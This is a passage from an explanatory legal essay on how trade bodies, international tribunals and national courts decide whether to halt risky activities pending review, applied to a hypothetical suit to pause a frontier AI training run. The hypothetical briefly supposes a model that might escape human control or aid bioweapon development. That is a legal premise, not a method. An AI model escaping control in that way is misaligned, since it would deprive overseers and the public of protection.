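Most of these halts began with a promise to review them when knowledge improved, but better knowledge did not end them automatically. Someone had to judge whether the evidence was good enough. Often that was left to governments that also opposed the activity for other reasons, and the halt continued unless they agreed to end it. The High Seas Treaty reverses this by limiting emergency measures to two years, so supporters have to win agreement on a replacement. But a halt with a short limit may expire before anyone has solved the problem. Anyone drafting a treaty to pause AI would have to choose between that risk and the risk of a halt that opponents of the activity can prolong.

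### What trade law requires of a provisional measure

A country that halts an activity at home may also keep out foreign products, and exporting countries can challenge this at the World Trade Organization (WTO). The WTO's agreement on sanitary measures has governed rules on food safety and on animal and plant diseases since 1995. It normally requires a government to base such rules on a scientific assessment of the risk.

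Article 5.7 allows a temporary exception. In a 1999 case about Japanese fruit imports, the WTO's Appellate Body divided it into four conditions, all of which a government must meet:

1. The relevant scientific evidence is insufficient.
2. The government bases the measure on the pertinent information that is available, including information from international organisations and other countries.
3. It tries to obtain the additional information it needs for a more objective assessment of the risk.
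4. It reviews the measure within a reasonable time.

Japan had required exporters to test each variety of fruit separately to show that their treatment killed a moth. It lost the case because it had neither looked for the right evidence nor reviewed the requirement in time, although its duty to do so had existed only since 1995. In another case against Japan, over apples, the Appellate Body said in 2003 that scientific uncertainty alone does not satisfy the first condition, which requires the evidence to be too poor for an adequate risk assessment. Article 5.7 is therefore narrower than the precautionary principle, which can apply even when scientists can assess a risk but remain uncertain about the result.

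Several of the moratoria above would have had difficulty meeting these conditions. The third requires a government relying on Article 5.7 to seek the missing information, so it cannot simply wait for research that nobody is doing.

### Europe's halt on modified crops

In the 1990s a company needed official approval to sell a genetically modified crop in the European Union. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would try to block new approvals until the EU had rules for labelling and tracing the products. The EU stopped approving crops, though it never passed a law imposing a halt. The United States, Canada and Argentina brought a case against the EU in 2003, and the EU denied that any moratorium existed.

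The WTO panel's 2006 report, known as *EC-Biotech*, found that the EU had applied a general de facto moratorium from June 1999 to August 2003, and that this breached the duty to complete approval procedures without undue delay. The panel also found undue delay in 24 of the 27 individual applications it examined. It ruled against nine national bans on crops that the EU had already approved, because the six countries responsible had not based them on a proper risk assessment. Article 5.7 did not justify the bans, since the EU's own scientific committees had assessed the crops and there was therefore enough evidence to judge the risk.

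The panel regarded the moratorium as a way of running the approval procedure, not as a sanitary measure in its own right. It therefore rejected the argument that the moratorium itself needed a risk assessment, and it never decided whether Article 5.7 could justify a general halt. It also did not decide whether modified crops were safe, rule that Europe had to approve them, or question Europe's right to require approval before sale.

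The EU had argued that it needed time because the science was developing and its legislation was inadequate. The panel did not accept either as a reason to withhold all decisions. Temporary halts are commonly meant to last until new rules are in place, which was the condition the five governments had named in 1999. The panel left open that a government might be justified in suspending all final approvals while it assessed new evidence, if that evidence contradicted the existing science and was relevant to every modified product.

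Nauru's complaint about the Seabed Authority resembles the complaint in *EC-Biotech*. In both cases, nobody formally refused an application, but the activity stayed on hold because the rules were unfinished. However, the duty to avoid undue delay applied in *EC-Biotech* comes from a trade agreement that does not govern the Authority.

### Could these duties reach a halt on AI?

Article 5.7 and the duty that Europe broke apply to risks such as pests, diseases, contaminated food and toxins. The agreement that contains them would not apply if a government stopped a chatbot because it might help someone attack a computer network.

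Another WTO agreement, on technical barriers to trade, may apply if the AI is part of a physical product, such as a medical device or a car. It requires governments to check whether products meet the rules as quickly as possible, and to avoid restricting trade more than necessary for a legitimate objective, such as human safety or national security. The agreement has no equivalent of Article 5.7, so a government that halted a product would have to defend the halt under these general tests.

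A model that users reach over the internet is more likely to count as a service. The General Agreement on Trade in Services gives foreign suppliers a right of access only in the sectors that a country has agreed to open. If the country requires a licence in one of those sectors, it must tell applicants its decision within a reasonable time after they submit a complete application. This is the closest parallel to the duty in *EC-Biotech*, but it would not apply to a statute that stopped all deployment for six months without any approval procedure, because there would be no applications to decide.

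Such a statute could still breach a market-access commitment. In a 2005 case about online gambling, the Appellate Body treated a complete ban on remote supply as a quota of zero. A government could defend the halt as necessary to protect public order or human life, but would then have to show that no less restrictive measure was reasonably available. It could also invoke its essential security interests. A halt that covered only foreign models would be harder to defend as a safety measure if domestic models were just as dangerous.

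Trade law applies less directly to a halt on training, because the halt restricts what developers do inside the country, whatever they later sell. It could still affect foreign firms that rent out computing power across borders. But only governments can bring WTO cases, and the usual remedy is an order to change the measure, without compensation for past losses. The *EC-Biotech* panel reported more than three years after the complaint, so a halt of a few months would probably be over long before a ruling.

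## From 1999: how international courts decide on interim measures

A WTO panel can take years to rule on a halt, but the International Court of Justice (ICJ) can order one within weeks of receiving a case. In 2022 it took 18 days to order Russia to suspend its invasion of Ukraine. States once rarely asked for such orders, known as provisional measures. Saengkrai and Yüksel (2026), in *The LaGrand effect*, found requests in only two of the Court's first 40 cases, up to 1970. By March 2024, states had made requests in 60 of 164 cases.

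### The test at the International Court of Justice

Article 41 of the Court's Statute, its governing treaty, allows the Court to indicate provisional measures to preserve either party's rights "if it considers that circumstances so require". The judges have turned this broad discretion into a list of conditions, and the applicant must meet all of them, so that a weak claim does not force a state to stop a lawful activity.

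The Court must appear at first sight (prima facie) to have jurisdiction over the case itself. Because this is only a first look, the Court can order measures and later find that it lacks jurisdiction. In 2008 it ordered Georgia and Russia to refrain from racial discrimination in the areas they had fought over, and in 2011 it decided that it could not hear the case. If the Court obviously lacks jurisdiction, it can end the case at once. In 2025 Sudan accused the United Arab Emirates of breaching the Genocide Convention by supporting a militia in Sudan's civil war, but the Emirates had refused the Court's jurisdiction when they joined that convention. According to Fietta's *ICJ declines jurisdiction in Sudan v. UAE*, a law firm's case note, the Court rejected Sudan's request on 5 May and removed the case from its list.

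The applicant must also show that the rights it wants to protect are plausible. Saengkrai and Yüksel describe two versions of this condition. In the lenient version, the right only needs a basis in law. When Belgium wanted Senegal to prosecute or extradite Hissène Habré, the former ruler of Chad, the Court accepted in 2009 that Belgium's claim rested on "a possible interpretation" of the Convention against Torture. The stricter version requires some evidence that the other state is violating the right. When The Gambia accused Myanmar of genocide against the Rohingya, the Court relied on United Nations reports of atrocities. The Court has used the stricter version in most recent cases, so an applicant needs evidence from the start.

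An interim measure must be linked to a right at stake in the case. In 1990 Guinea-Bissau asked the Court to stop activities in waters it disputed with Senegal. The Court refused because the lawsuit was only about whether an arbitration award was valid, and stopping the activities would not have protected any right at stake in it.

Finally, there must be a real and imminent risk of irreparable prejudice before the Court gives its judgment. In 1991 Finland asked the Court to stop Denmark from building a bridge that would be too low for drilling rigs made in Finnish shipyards. The Court refused because the bridge would not block the strait before the end of 1994, and it expected to rule by then. It also warned that Denmark might later have to alter or remove the bridge. Denmark paid Finland to settle the case the following year.

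It is hard to predict how the judges will apply these conditions. *Provisional Measures at the Crossroads* points to three recent cases in which the Court refused measures after discussing only a few of the conditions. A 2025 commentary on Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law website, warns that this flexibility may lead to arbitrary decisions.

### How the orders became binding

In 1982 police in Arizona arrested Karl and Walter LaGrand, two German brothers, after an attempted bank robbery in which the manager was murdered. A state court sentenced both to death. A 1963 treaty required the authorities to tell the brothers that they could contact the German consulate. Nobody did, and Germany only learned of the case from the brothers ten years later.

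Arizona executed Karl on 24 February 1999. Germany sued the United States on the evening of 2 March, about 27 hours before Walter's execution. The next day the ICJ indicated that the United States should take all measures at its disposal to keep him alive until the court had decided the case. The US government's lawyer told the Supreme Court that the order was not binding, and Arizona executed Walter that day.

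Article 41 is ambiguous about whether such orders are binding. The English text refers to measures that "ought to be taken", which sounds like advice, but the equally authentic French text has *doivent être prises*, or "must be taken". The ICJ's *LaGrand Case (Germany v. United States of America) (Merits)* (2001) resolved this by looking at the Statute's purpose, which is to enable the Court to settle disputes by binding decisions. The Court could not do so if one party were free to destroy the disputed right while the case was pending, so its provisional measures are binding. By thirteen votes to two, the judges found that the United States had breached the order.

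The United States had argued that it had very little time and that its federal system limited what it could do, but the ICJ found that the American authorities had not taken all the steps open to them. The court would probably respond the same way to a national government that blamed a state or province for allowing an activity to continue.

Once the orders were binding, states had more reason to request them and judges had more reason to hesitate before granting them. Seven judges who dissented from the 2008 order on Georgia and Russia argued that the Court now had to be "all the more vigilant" about the conditions for granting measures. Saengkrai and Yüksel looked for these effects in every request up to the end of 2024. After 2001, states asked for more measures, and the Court granted fewer requests in full and more in part. The change was greatest in cases that involved neither an imminent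 threat to human life nor active fighting, where the Court granted markedly fewer requests. This does not prove that the judges became stricter, because states may have brought weaker requests once a successful one was worth more.

### The broader test in the law of the sea

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires its parties to accept binding settlement of most disputes about it. Many cases go to an arbitral tribunal, which takes months to set up. In the meantime, under Article 290, either side can ask the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) for provisional measures. ITLOS can order them only if it finds that the arbitrators would prima facie have jurisdiction and that the matter is too urgent to wait for them. The arbitrators can later change or cancel the measures.

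Like Article 41, Article 290 protects the rights of the parties, but it also allows measures "to prevent serious harm to the marine environment". This harm only has to be serious, not irreparable, and the applicant doesn't have to present it as an injury to itself. The convention expressly requires states to comply promptly, so the dispute over wording in LaGrand could not arise.

The two tests are closer in practice than their wording suggests. When the case is about a state's rights, judges applying Article 290 have also asked whether those rights are plausible and whether there is a real and imminent risk of irreparable prejudice.

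### Southern bluefin tuna: a halt despite disputed science

Australia, Japan and New Zealand divided their southern bluefin tuna catch into national quotas. In 1998 Japan began an experimental fishing programme on top of its quota, arguing that scientists needed the extra catch to find out whether the stock could recover. In July 1999 Australia and New Zealand asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) to stop the programme immediately.

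ITLOS's *Southern Bluefin Tuna Cases (New Zealand v. Japan; Australia v. Japan)* (1999) records that all three governments agreed that the stock was at its lowest level ever but disagreed about whether the experiment endangered it. Japan argued that the dispute was scientific, not legal. It suggested that if the judges ordered anything, they should order six months of negotiations, after which independent scientists would settle any remaining disagreements.

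The judges admitted that they could not "conclusively assess the scientific evidence", but they didn't treat this as a reason to wait. They decided that the parties should act with "prudence and caution" and, on 27 August 1999, issued an order with two main limits:

- By 20 votes to 2, they barred all three countries from experimental fishing unless the other two agreed or the catch counted towards the national quota.
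- By 18 votes to 4, they held annual catches to the last agreed quotas, which were 6,065 tonnes for Japan, 5,265 for Australia and 420 for New Zealand.

As in the nuclear tests case of 1973, scientific doubt counted against the activity. Australia and New Zealand had asked for an order to follow the precautionary principle, and the judges reached much the same result without naming it. The halt was narrow, since commercial fishing continued and Japan could go on experimenting within its quota. It was also short, because in August 2000 the arbitrators decided that they had no jurisdiction after all and cancelled the measures.

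### MOX Plant and Pulp Mills: requests that came too early

In November 2001 Ireland asked ITLOS to suspend British permission for a plant at Sellafield, on the Irish Sea, that would make new nuclear fuel from spent fuel. Ireland feared pollution of the sea and accidents during the transport of radioactive material. The arbitrators were due to take over in early February 2002, so ITLOS had to consider only the next two months. The United Kingdom promised that the plant would cause no additional sea transports until the summer. ITLOS's *Order in the MOX Plant Case (Ireland v. United Kingdom)* (2001) recorded this promise and found no urgent need to suspend the permission.

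The judges did not stop the plant, but they ordered the two governments to begin consultations at once, exchange information about its possible effects, monitor the risks and devise measures against pollution where appropriate. They reasoned that states have a duty to cooperate in preventing marine pollution, and that judges could protect the rights arising from that duty. Each government had to report within two weeks. Ireland therefore gained access to information without proving that the plant was dangerous. In 2003 the arbitrators also refused to stop the plant, and Ireland later dropped the case after a European Union court ruled that it should not have brought it.

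In 2006 Argentina asked the ICJ to make Uruguay suspend construction of two pulp mills on the river between them. Uruguay argued that the Court should first check whether Argentina's claim had an adequate legal basis, which was an early form of the plausibility condition. The Court did not take up this argument. It refused the request by 14 votes to 1, mainly because there was no imminent threat. Building the mills did not pollute the river, and the first was not expected to operate before August 2007. Argentina also had not shown that pollution from the mills would be irreparable. As in the Danish bridge case, the Court added that Uruguay was building at its own risk.

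The mill opened in November 2007 and the Court did not give its final judgment until 2010, so the river was exposed for more than two years in between. Argentina could have made a new request when the opening was near, but it would have needed better evidence of the damage. If an objector asks early, the harm may be too remote for a court to act on, but by the time the harm is close, the project may be finished and much more expensive to stop.

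### Land Reclamation and Ghana/Côte d'Ivoire: work already under way

In 2003, Malaysia asked ITLOS to suspend Singapore's land reclamation in the narrow waters the two countries share. The judges unanimously ordered the two governments to appoint a group of independent experts, who would have a year to study the effects of the work and propose ways to deal with any harm. They did not order a general stop, but they directed Singapore not to carry out the work in a way that might irreparably prejudice Malaysia's rights or seriously harm the marine environment. Singapore had promised to take no irreversible step on one contested part of the site while the experts worked.

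The experts reported in November 2004, and the two governments settled the dispute in April 2005. Singapore changed the design and compensated Malaysian fishermen. The order worked well because both governments had helped set up the study and were prepared to accept its findings.

In 2015 Côte d'Ivoire asked a special chamber of ITLOS to halt all of Ghana's oil exploration and production in an area of seabed both countries claimed. The chamber accepted that drilling changes the seabed permanently and that money might not fully make up for this. But a complete stop would have cost Ghana and its contractors a great deal, and idle equipment could have deteriorated and polluted the sea. The chamber therefore barred new drilling but allowed work on existing wells to continue. Ghana had to monitor all activities strictly and continuously, and keep confidential information about the seabed from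 being used against Côte d'Ivoire.

Two years later the chamber drew the boundary largely as Ghana had wanted, so a complete halt would have stopped Ghana from producing oil that turned out to be its own.

### Why judges rarely order a full stop

Judges did not stop the whole activity in any of these five cases. They mostly ordered the parties to share information, monitor the risks and avoid new irreversible steps.

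This is a sensible response to weak evidence. A duty to share test results does the respondent little harm if the claim later fails, and it may produce the evidence the judges lacked. A ban on new steps stops the respondent from completing the disputed action before the court rules. Governments can make even these orders unnecessary by giving a formal promise. In 2009 the ICJ refused Belgium's request because Senegal had assured the court that Habré would not leave the country.

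The approach lets the activity continue while people study it. That is acceptable if damage builds up slowly and the other side can see it, as with a coastline that takes years to fill in, but the approach gives little protection against a sudden accident. Judges order full stops when people are already dying or about to die, as in LaGrand and Ukraine's case against Russia, but governments have most reason to resist those orders.

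### Whether states obey

Before 2001, states frequently disregarded the ICJ's orders, according to *Thou Shalt not Violate Provisional Measures* (2001), which cites cases from 1951, 1972, 1979 and 1993. Noncompliance has continued since the orders became binding. On 16 March 2022 the Court ordered Russia, by 13 votes to 2, to suspend its military operations in Ukraine immediately, but Russia continued the war. In February 2024 the Court decided that it had no jurisdiction over the claim on which the order had rested, that the invasion breached the Genocide Convention.

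On 1 May 2025 the Court ordered Venezuela not to hold elections in a territory that Guyana governs and Venezuela claims. Venezuela elected a governor for the territory later that month. It held the vote on its own side of the border, so it had some basis for arguing that it had complied.

States have complied better with the orders about the sea. Singapore took part in the expert study, and the chamber found in 2017 that Ghana had not breached its order. These orders required less, and the states had agreed in advance to the system that issued them. But apparent compliance can be misleading. In the tuna case, ITLOS relied on Australia, Japan and New Zealand to report on their own compliance. A 2006 review of the Japanese market suggested that far more southern bluefin had been sold there over many years than fleets had declared, and Japan's quota was cut by about half.

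The legal consequences of disobeying an order are mild. Saengkrai and Yüksel find that the ICJ usually only declares that the state has breached its obligation. Nicaragua broke an order about a border area it disputed with Costa Rica, which forced Costa Rica to return to the Court for a second order. The Court refused even to make Nicaragua pay the costs of the extra proceedings, though four judges objected.

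The Court can still find that a state breached an interim order even if the related claim in the main case fails. In 2017 it ordered Russia to stop restricting the Mejlis, the representative body of the Crimean Tatars. In 2024 it found that Ukraine had not proved that Russia's ban on the Mejlis was discriminatory, but that Russia had broken the order by keeping the ban in place. Since 2020 the Court has also been able to appoint a committee of three of its judges to monitor compliance. The committee can advise the Court on what to do, but it cannot punish anyone.

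### A dangerous training run in another country

Suppose a company is about to train a frontier model, and a neighbouring country fears the model will escape human control or help someone make a biological weapon. Only states can appear before the ICJ, so the neighbour would have to sue the country hosting the training, not the company. Assume for now that both countries accept the Court's jurisdiction.

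The neighbour would first need a plausible right. It could rely on the long-established duty of states not to knowingly let their territory be used to harm other states. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) go further in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*. They treat the precautionary principle as a general principle of international law and conclude that the right to life obliges states to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. They acknowledge that lawyers still debate the principle's exact limits and that scientists have no consensus on the danger.

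These arguments would probably satisfy the lenient version of the plausibility condition, but the stricter version would require evidence that the host country was failing in its duty. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought that AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The survey shows that the fear is respectable, but it isn't evidence about a particular training run. Test results from the developer's previous model would be much more useful, especially if that model had behaved dangerously and the government had done nothing.

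The neighbour could easily establish the link if it asked for something specific, such as a pause in this training run or access to the run's safety tests. A request to stop all AI research in the host country would go well beyond the right the neighbour was trying to protect.

The two countries would mainly argue about whether the risk was real and imminent. The host country would rely on *Pulp Mills*, comparing training to building the mill and deployment to operating it. It would say the neighbour should return to court when the company was ready to deploy. The neighbour could reply that the comparison fails because the company may start using the model internally before anyone outside knows it is finished. Thieves could also copy the weights, and a court cannot recall a stolen model the way Uruguay could have dismantled a mill.

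The neighbour's reply makes a strong point about timing, since a training run usually takes months and a judgment takes years. But it does not show that this model will be dangerous, and the doubt that was enough in the nuclear tests case would not be enough today. The host country could also weaken the case by promising not to deploy the model before a certain date, as the United Kingdom made a similar promise about its sea transports. Article 290 would give more weight to scientific doubt, but only if the neighbour could show a threat to the sea.

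Judging by past cases, the judges would probably let the training continue and order the two governments to exchange information and appoint joint experts. They might also forbid an irreversible step, such as publishing the weights. One reason for letting Ghana continue was that idle oil equipment may deteriorate. That reason would not apply here, because a developer can save a partly trained model and resume later. A short pause would therefore be easier to justify, although the company would still lose money on unused processors.

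An order to share information would also be harder to enforce than it was for Malaysia, which could observe the shared waters from its own side. A country cannot examine a training run from across the border. The ICJ can ask a government for documents, but if the government refuses, the Court's Statute provides only that the refusal be formally noted.

### The obstacle of consent

If the training took place in the United States or China, the two leading countries in AI, the case would probably fail on jurisdiction before the court considered any of this. About 75 states have made general declarations accepting the ICJ's jurisdiction, but neither the United States nor China has one in force. The United States ended its acceptance in 1986, after Nicaragua sued it for supporting rebels. The People's Republic of China disowned the previous Chinese government's acceptance in 1972 and has not made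 its own.

A state can also accept jurisdiction through a particular treaty, as the United States had done in LaGrand, though it withdrew from that treaty in 2005. The United States and China have both joined the Genocide Convention, but with reservations that bar suits against them under it without their consent, so a claim against either would meet the same obstacle as Sudan's. The United States has not joined the Convention on the Law of the Sea. China has, but it has excluded several kinds of dispute, including those about military activities.

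A lawsuit against the United Kingdom would have better prospects. The UK accepts the Court's jurisdiction with some exceptions, including disputes with other Commonwealth members, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. But the processors that train a British laboratory's models may be abroad.

A government can also consent after another state has sued it, as France did in cases that the Republic of the Congo and Djibouti brought in the 2000s. Until it consents, the Court's rules bar the judges from taking any action in the case, including ordering interim measures.

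## From 2006: how national courts decide whether to stop a risky activity before trial

Unlike a state at the ICJ, a company cannot avoid its own country's courts by withholding consent. But anyone who wants a national judge to stop a risky activity before trial has to show a legal right to the order and a good reason not to wait. American, English and German judges approach this differently, though all of them have trouble with harm that is very unlikely but would be enormous.

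### The American test

In 2007 the US Navy began 14 training exercises off southern California. The exercises used sonar, which sends loud pulses of sound through the water, to find quiet submarines. Environmental groups argued that the sonar injured whales and dolphins, and that the Navy should first have written a full environmental impact statement under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA). This law requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major actions but lets them go ahead whatever they find. A district judge let the exercises continue on six conditions. The Navy challenged two of them, which required it to shut off the sonar whenever a marine mammal came within 2,200 yards (two kilometres) and to cut the sonar's power by 75 percent in certain water conditions.

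The U.S. Supreme Court's *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc* (2008) removed both conditions. Under its test, an applicant for a preliminary injunction must establish that:

1. the applicant is likely to win at trial;
2. the applicant is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order;
3. the balance of equities, a comparison of what each side stands to lose, favours the applicant;
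4. the order is in the public interest.

The lower courts had held that an applicant with a strong legal case needs to show only a possibility of irreparable harm. The Supreme Court called this too lenient, because a preliminary injunction is an extraordinary remedy that requires a clear showing. It restrains someone before any court has found them in the wrong. Almost any activity could cause irreparable harm, so this test would screen out very few requests.

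The justices did not decide whether the groups were likely to win at trial, because they thought the balance of equities and the public interest settled the matter. In their view, the danger of sending poorly trained crews against enemy submarines clearly outweighed the harm to an unknown number of marine mammals.

The Supreme Court treated the two sides' forecasts differently. The appeal court had dismissed the Navy's worries as speculative because the Navy had never trained under the new conditions. The Supreme Court replied that defendants almost always lack such experience when someone seeks an injunction to change their conduct, and it deferred to the Navy officers' predictions. The environmental groups had to show that their predictions were likely to come true. An AI developer with government support could seek similar deference by arguing that a halt would endanger national security.

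The Navy expected to finish its impact statement in January 2009, a month after the last exercise. Justice Ginsburg argued in dissent that claimants use such statements to discover environmental harm, so those who have been denied one should be able to rely more on the strength of their legal case. The majority noted that the Navy had used sonar in the area for 40 years, and that this was not "a new type of activity with completely unknown effects on the environment". That remark leaves some room for claimants who want to halt a new technology.

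Lawyers disagree about how much *Winter* changed. Before 2008, many courts used a sliding scale, under which a strong showing on one factor could make up for a weak one on another. Akin Gump's *United States Supreme Court Tightens Standard for Preliminary and Permanent Injunctions* (2008), a law firm's note to clients, describes the decision as rejecting that approach. Ginsburg wrote that the Court had never rejected it. Appeal courts have since split. The appeal court for the western states, including California, decided in 2011 that an applicant may still succeed by raising serious questions about the law if the hardships tip sharply in the applicant's favour and irreparable harm is likely. In those states, a very large harm can make up for a doubtful legal claim, but not for a low probability of harm.

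Judges can still grant injunctions under this test. Four months after *Winter*, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California granted a preliminary injunction in *Save Strawberry Canyon v. Department of Energy* (2009), a NEPA case about a planned supercomputer building in the hills above Berkeley. US regulators often have to meet the same test when a statute has them ask a court for an injunction. In 2024 the Supreme Court applied the four factors to a federal labour agency's request for an injunction against Starbucks.

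### When breaking the law is not enough

In *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the patent appeal court's rule that a patent owner who won should normally get a permanent injunction. A jury had found that eBay infringed a patent on a method of selling goods online. Under the decision, a winning owner must still show that the harm is irreparable, that money would be inadequate, that the balance of hardships justifies an injunction and that an injunction would not damage the public interest. Judges soon applied the decision well beyond patents.

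In 2005 the US Department of Agriculture approved a variety of alfalfa, a crop grown for animal feed, that Monsanto had modified to survive a weedkiller. The department did not write an environmental impact statement. Growers of conventional alfalfa seed sued, fearing that bees would carry the modified genes into their fields. In 2007 a district judge found that the department had broken the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA). He cancelled the approval, banned almost all new planting nationwide until the department had completed the statement, and barred the department from allowing even limited planting in the meantime.

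In *Monsanto v. Geertson Seed Farms* (2010), the Supreme Court overturned both bans by seven votes to one. The justices rejected the lower courts' presumption that a breach of NEPA normally calls for an injunction. The department might have allowed planting only in places so remote that the growers faced no appreciable risk, and the growers could have sued again if it had allowed something more dangerous. The nationwide ban on planting was also unnecessary, because cancelling the approval had already made new planting illegal.

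The decision therefore did not put the crop back on sale. Planting remained illegal until January 2011, when the department approved it again after finishing its study. The judge had effectively halted the crop by cancelling its approval, which did not require proof of irreparable harm. This would not work against most American AI developers, because they need no federal licence to train or release a model. With no approval for a judge to cancel, a claimant has to meet the test for an injunction.

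### England: a lower threshold and a promise to pay

English judges do not require an applicant for an interim injunction to show a likely win. In *American Cyanamid v. Ethicon* (1975), a patent case about surgical stitches, the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that there only has to be a serious question to be tried. Judges should not try to resolve conflicts of evidence or difficult points of law at this stage. Instead, they ask:

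1. Would damages after the trial be enough for the claimant? If so, and the defendant could pay them, the judge normally refuses the order.
2. If not, would damages be enough for a defendant who was wrongly stopped? If so, and the claimant could pay them, this favours the order.
3. If there is doubt about either, where does the balance of convenience lie? When the other considerations are evenly balanced, the judge usually preserves the existing state of affairs.

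The claimant normally has to promise to compensate the defendant if the injunction turns out to have been wrong. This discourages weak claims but also deters people with strong claims and little money. A charity that halted the training of a frontier model could owe far more than it has. Judges can limit or waive the promise, particularly when a public authority is enforcing the law. American courts similarly require the applicant to provide security, though judges in environmental cases have often accepted a token sum.

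The threshold is higher if the defendant has not yet done anything wrong. Lawyers call an order against feared future harm a *quia timet* injunction, from the Latin for "because he fears". In 1893 a judge refused to stop Manchester from building a smallpox hospital because the objectors had not shown a strong probability that the feared harm would occur. Later judges have been more flexible. In a 2018 case about possible trespassers on a building site in Leeds, the High Court asked first whether there was a strong probability that the defendant would violate the claimant's rights. If so, it asked whether the harm would be so grave and irreparable that damages would be inadequate even if a court issued an immediate order once the violation began.

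The second question would help someone trying to stop a developer from publishing a dangerous model's weights, since an order issued after publication would come too late. But the claimant would still have to show that publication was likely and would violate one of their own rights.

### Germany: comparing the consequences

In a German civil case, someone seeking an order to stop an activity before trial must make both the legal claim and the urgency credible, and may use sworn statements instead of full proof. If the order was unjustified from the start, the applicant must compensate the other side, even if the applicant acted in good faith.

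The Federal Constitutional Court, which decides whether the German state has violated fundamental rights, uses a different method. It refuses an interim order if the complaint is inadmissible or obviously unfounded. Otherwise, it usually sets aside the question of who is likely to win and compares the damage from refusing the order if the complaint later succeeds with the damage from granting it if the complaint later fails. It then chooses the option that would do less damage.

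This method is practical when the legal question is too difficult to answer quickly. But once a complaint has passed the first check, the court gives it the same weight whether it will probably fail or probably succeed. An American judge proposed a formula that takes the chance of success into account.

### A formula for the two errors

In *American Hospital Supply v. Hospital Products* (1986), a manufacturer of surgical staplers had ended its contract with a distributor, which wanted an injunction to keep the contract alive until trial. Judge Richard Posner, writing for a federal appeal court, held that a judge should grant a preliminary injunction if

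P × Hc > (1 − P) × Hd

P is the probability that the claimant will win at trial. Hc is the irreparable harm to the claimant if the judge refuses the order, and Hd is the irreparable harm to the defendant if the judge grants it. The left side is the expected harm from wrongly refusing the order, and the right side is the expected harm from wrongly granting it. Posner presented this as a summary of the traditional factors, not a new rule. Judge Luther Swygert dissented and predicted that lawyers would start presenting their arguments as calculations.

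Suppose a village wants to stop a quarry from blasting because it may ruin the village's wells. The judge thinks the village has a 40 percent chance of winning at trial. If the blasting continues until then, the village will suffer $2 million of damage that it can never recover. If the blasting stops, the quarry will lose $1 million. The expected cost of letting the blasting continue is 0.4 × $2 million, or $800,000. The expected cost of stopping it is 0.6 × $1 million, or $600,000, so the judge should stop it. If the village's chance were 30 percent, the expected costs would be $600,000 and $700,000, and the judge should let the blasting continue. The two costs are equal when the village's chance of winning is one third.

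Small errors in these estimates matter only in close cases, and judges have experience of wells, quarries and lost profits.

### When the feared harm is enormous

Suppose the claimant says that a machine might destroy the Earth. *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009) multiplies $5 million, a standard economic value for a human life, by a population of six billion, for a loss of $30 quadrillion. If a halt would cost the operator $1 billion, the formula requires one whenever the claimant's chance of being right is more than about one in 30 million. Even a judge who was 99.9999 percent certain that the claimant was wrong would have to stop the machine, because a one-in-a-million chance of losing $30 quadrillion is an expected loss of $30 billion.

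The claimant can strengthen the case without new evidence by including future generations. Johnson also values a year of human life at $129,000 and assumes that six billion people live on Earth for another five billion years. The loss is then $3.87 septillion, and a chance of about one in four quadrillion is enough to justify the halt. Nobody can estimate a probability that small, and almost any alarming claim would succeed if the disaster were big enough.

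(These calculations treat the chance of winning the lawsuit as the chance that the disaster will happen. A claimant could also win by proving that a small risk was unreasonable, and the two numbers would then differ.)

The defendant can also exaggerate the harm of a halt. Johnson quotes the physicist Stephen Hawking as saying that a large particle collider was vital if humanity was not to "stultify and eventually die out". If a judge accepted that, the formula would include extinction as a possible harm of granting the injunction as well as of denying it. AI developers could similarly argue that a halt would delay cures for deadly diseases.

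Moderate changes in assumptions can reverse the result of a cost-benefit analysis. In a book on catastrophes, Posner estimated the costs and benefits of a collider on Long Island, New York. Assuming a one-in-ten-million annual risk of destroying the Earth, he found a net loss of $100 million. He admitted that his figure for the annual research benefit, $250 million, was arbitrary. Johnson raised it to $350 million and reduced Posner's value of a life from $50,000 to $35,000, which turned the loss into a gain of $1.1 billion.

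The likelihood requirement in *Winter* rules out an injunction based on a one-in-a-million risk. Read literally, it also rules out an injunction against an activity alleged to have a 5 percent chance of killing a million people, even though most people would want a judge to stop it.

An older American case went to the opposite extreme. A Kentucky coal company wanted to remove the coal pillars supporting its mine, which lay under a mountain beside a railway. Experts were evenly divided on whether this was safe. The trial judge refused an injunction because a landslide would kill people only if it hit a passing train. As Johnson recounts, an appeal court reversed him in 1946 and wrote that a court "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". Judges cannot apply this literally, because ordinary trains also carry some risk of killing people.

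American courts can also reject a claim before weighing anything if they find that the claimant has no standing to sue. Standing requires a concrete injury, actual or imminent, that the defendant caused and that a court can remedy. In 2009 the Supreme Court rejected an environmental organisation's argument that, with so many members, it was statistically probable that the government's forestry rules would harm one of them. Mank (2010), in *Summers v. Earth Island Institute*, expects the decision to matter most in the western states, where courts had been more generous to claimants. He has argued elsewhere that a "realistic threat" of harm would be a better test.

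The alfalfa growers had standing because the risk of contamination forced them to pay for tests and precautions, whether or not contamination happened. People who fear an AI model could rely on the same reasoning if, for example, they had to pay for stronger computer security because of it. A general fear of extinction does not create a similar expense.

### The lawsuits against the Large Hadron Collider

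The Large Hadron Collider is a machine under the border between France and Switzerland that smashes atomic nuclei together. It belongs to CERN, a research organisation run by European governments. Before it started in 2008, a few critics warned that it might make microscopic black holes that would grow and swallow the Earth.

CERN's scientists answered that cosmic rays already hit planets and stars with more energy than the collider can produce. Any black holes these collisions created on Earth might fly straight through it, but dense stars called white dwarfs would trap them, yet old white dwarfs still exist.

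Suing CERN directly was difficult because treaties give it immunity in both host countries. According to Johnson, a Swiss court dismissed a case against it for this reason in 2008. Other opponents tried to challenge CERN indirectly by suing governments that supported it.

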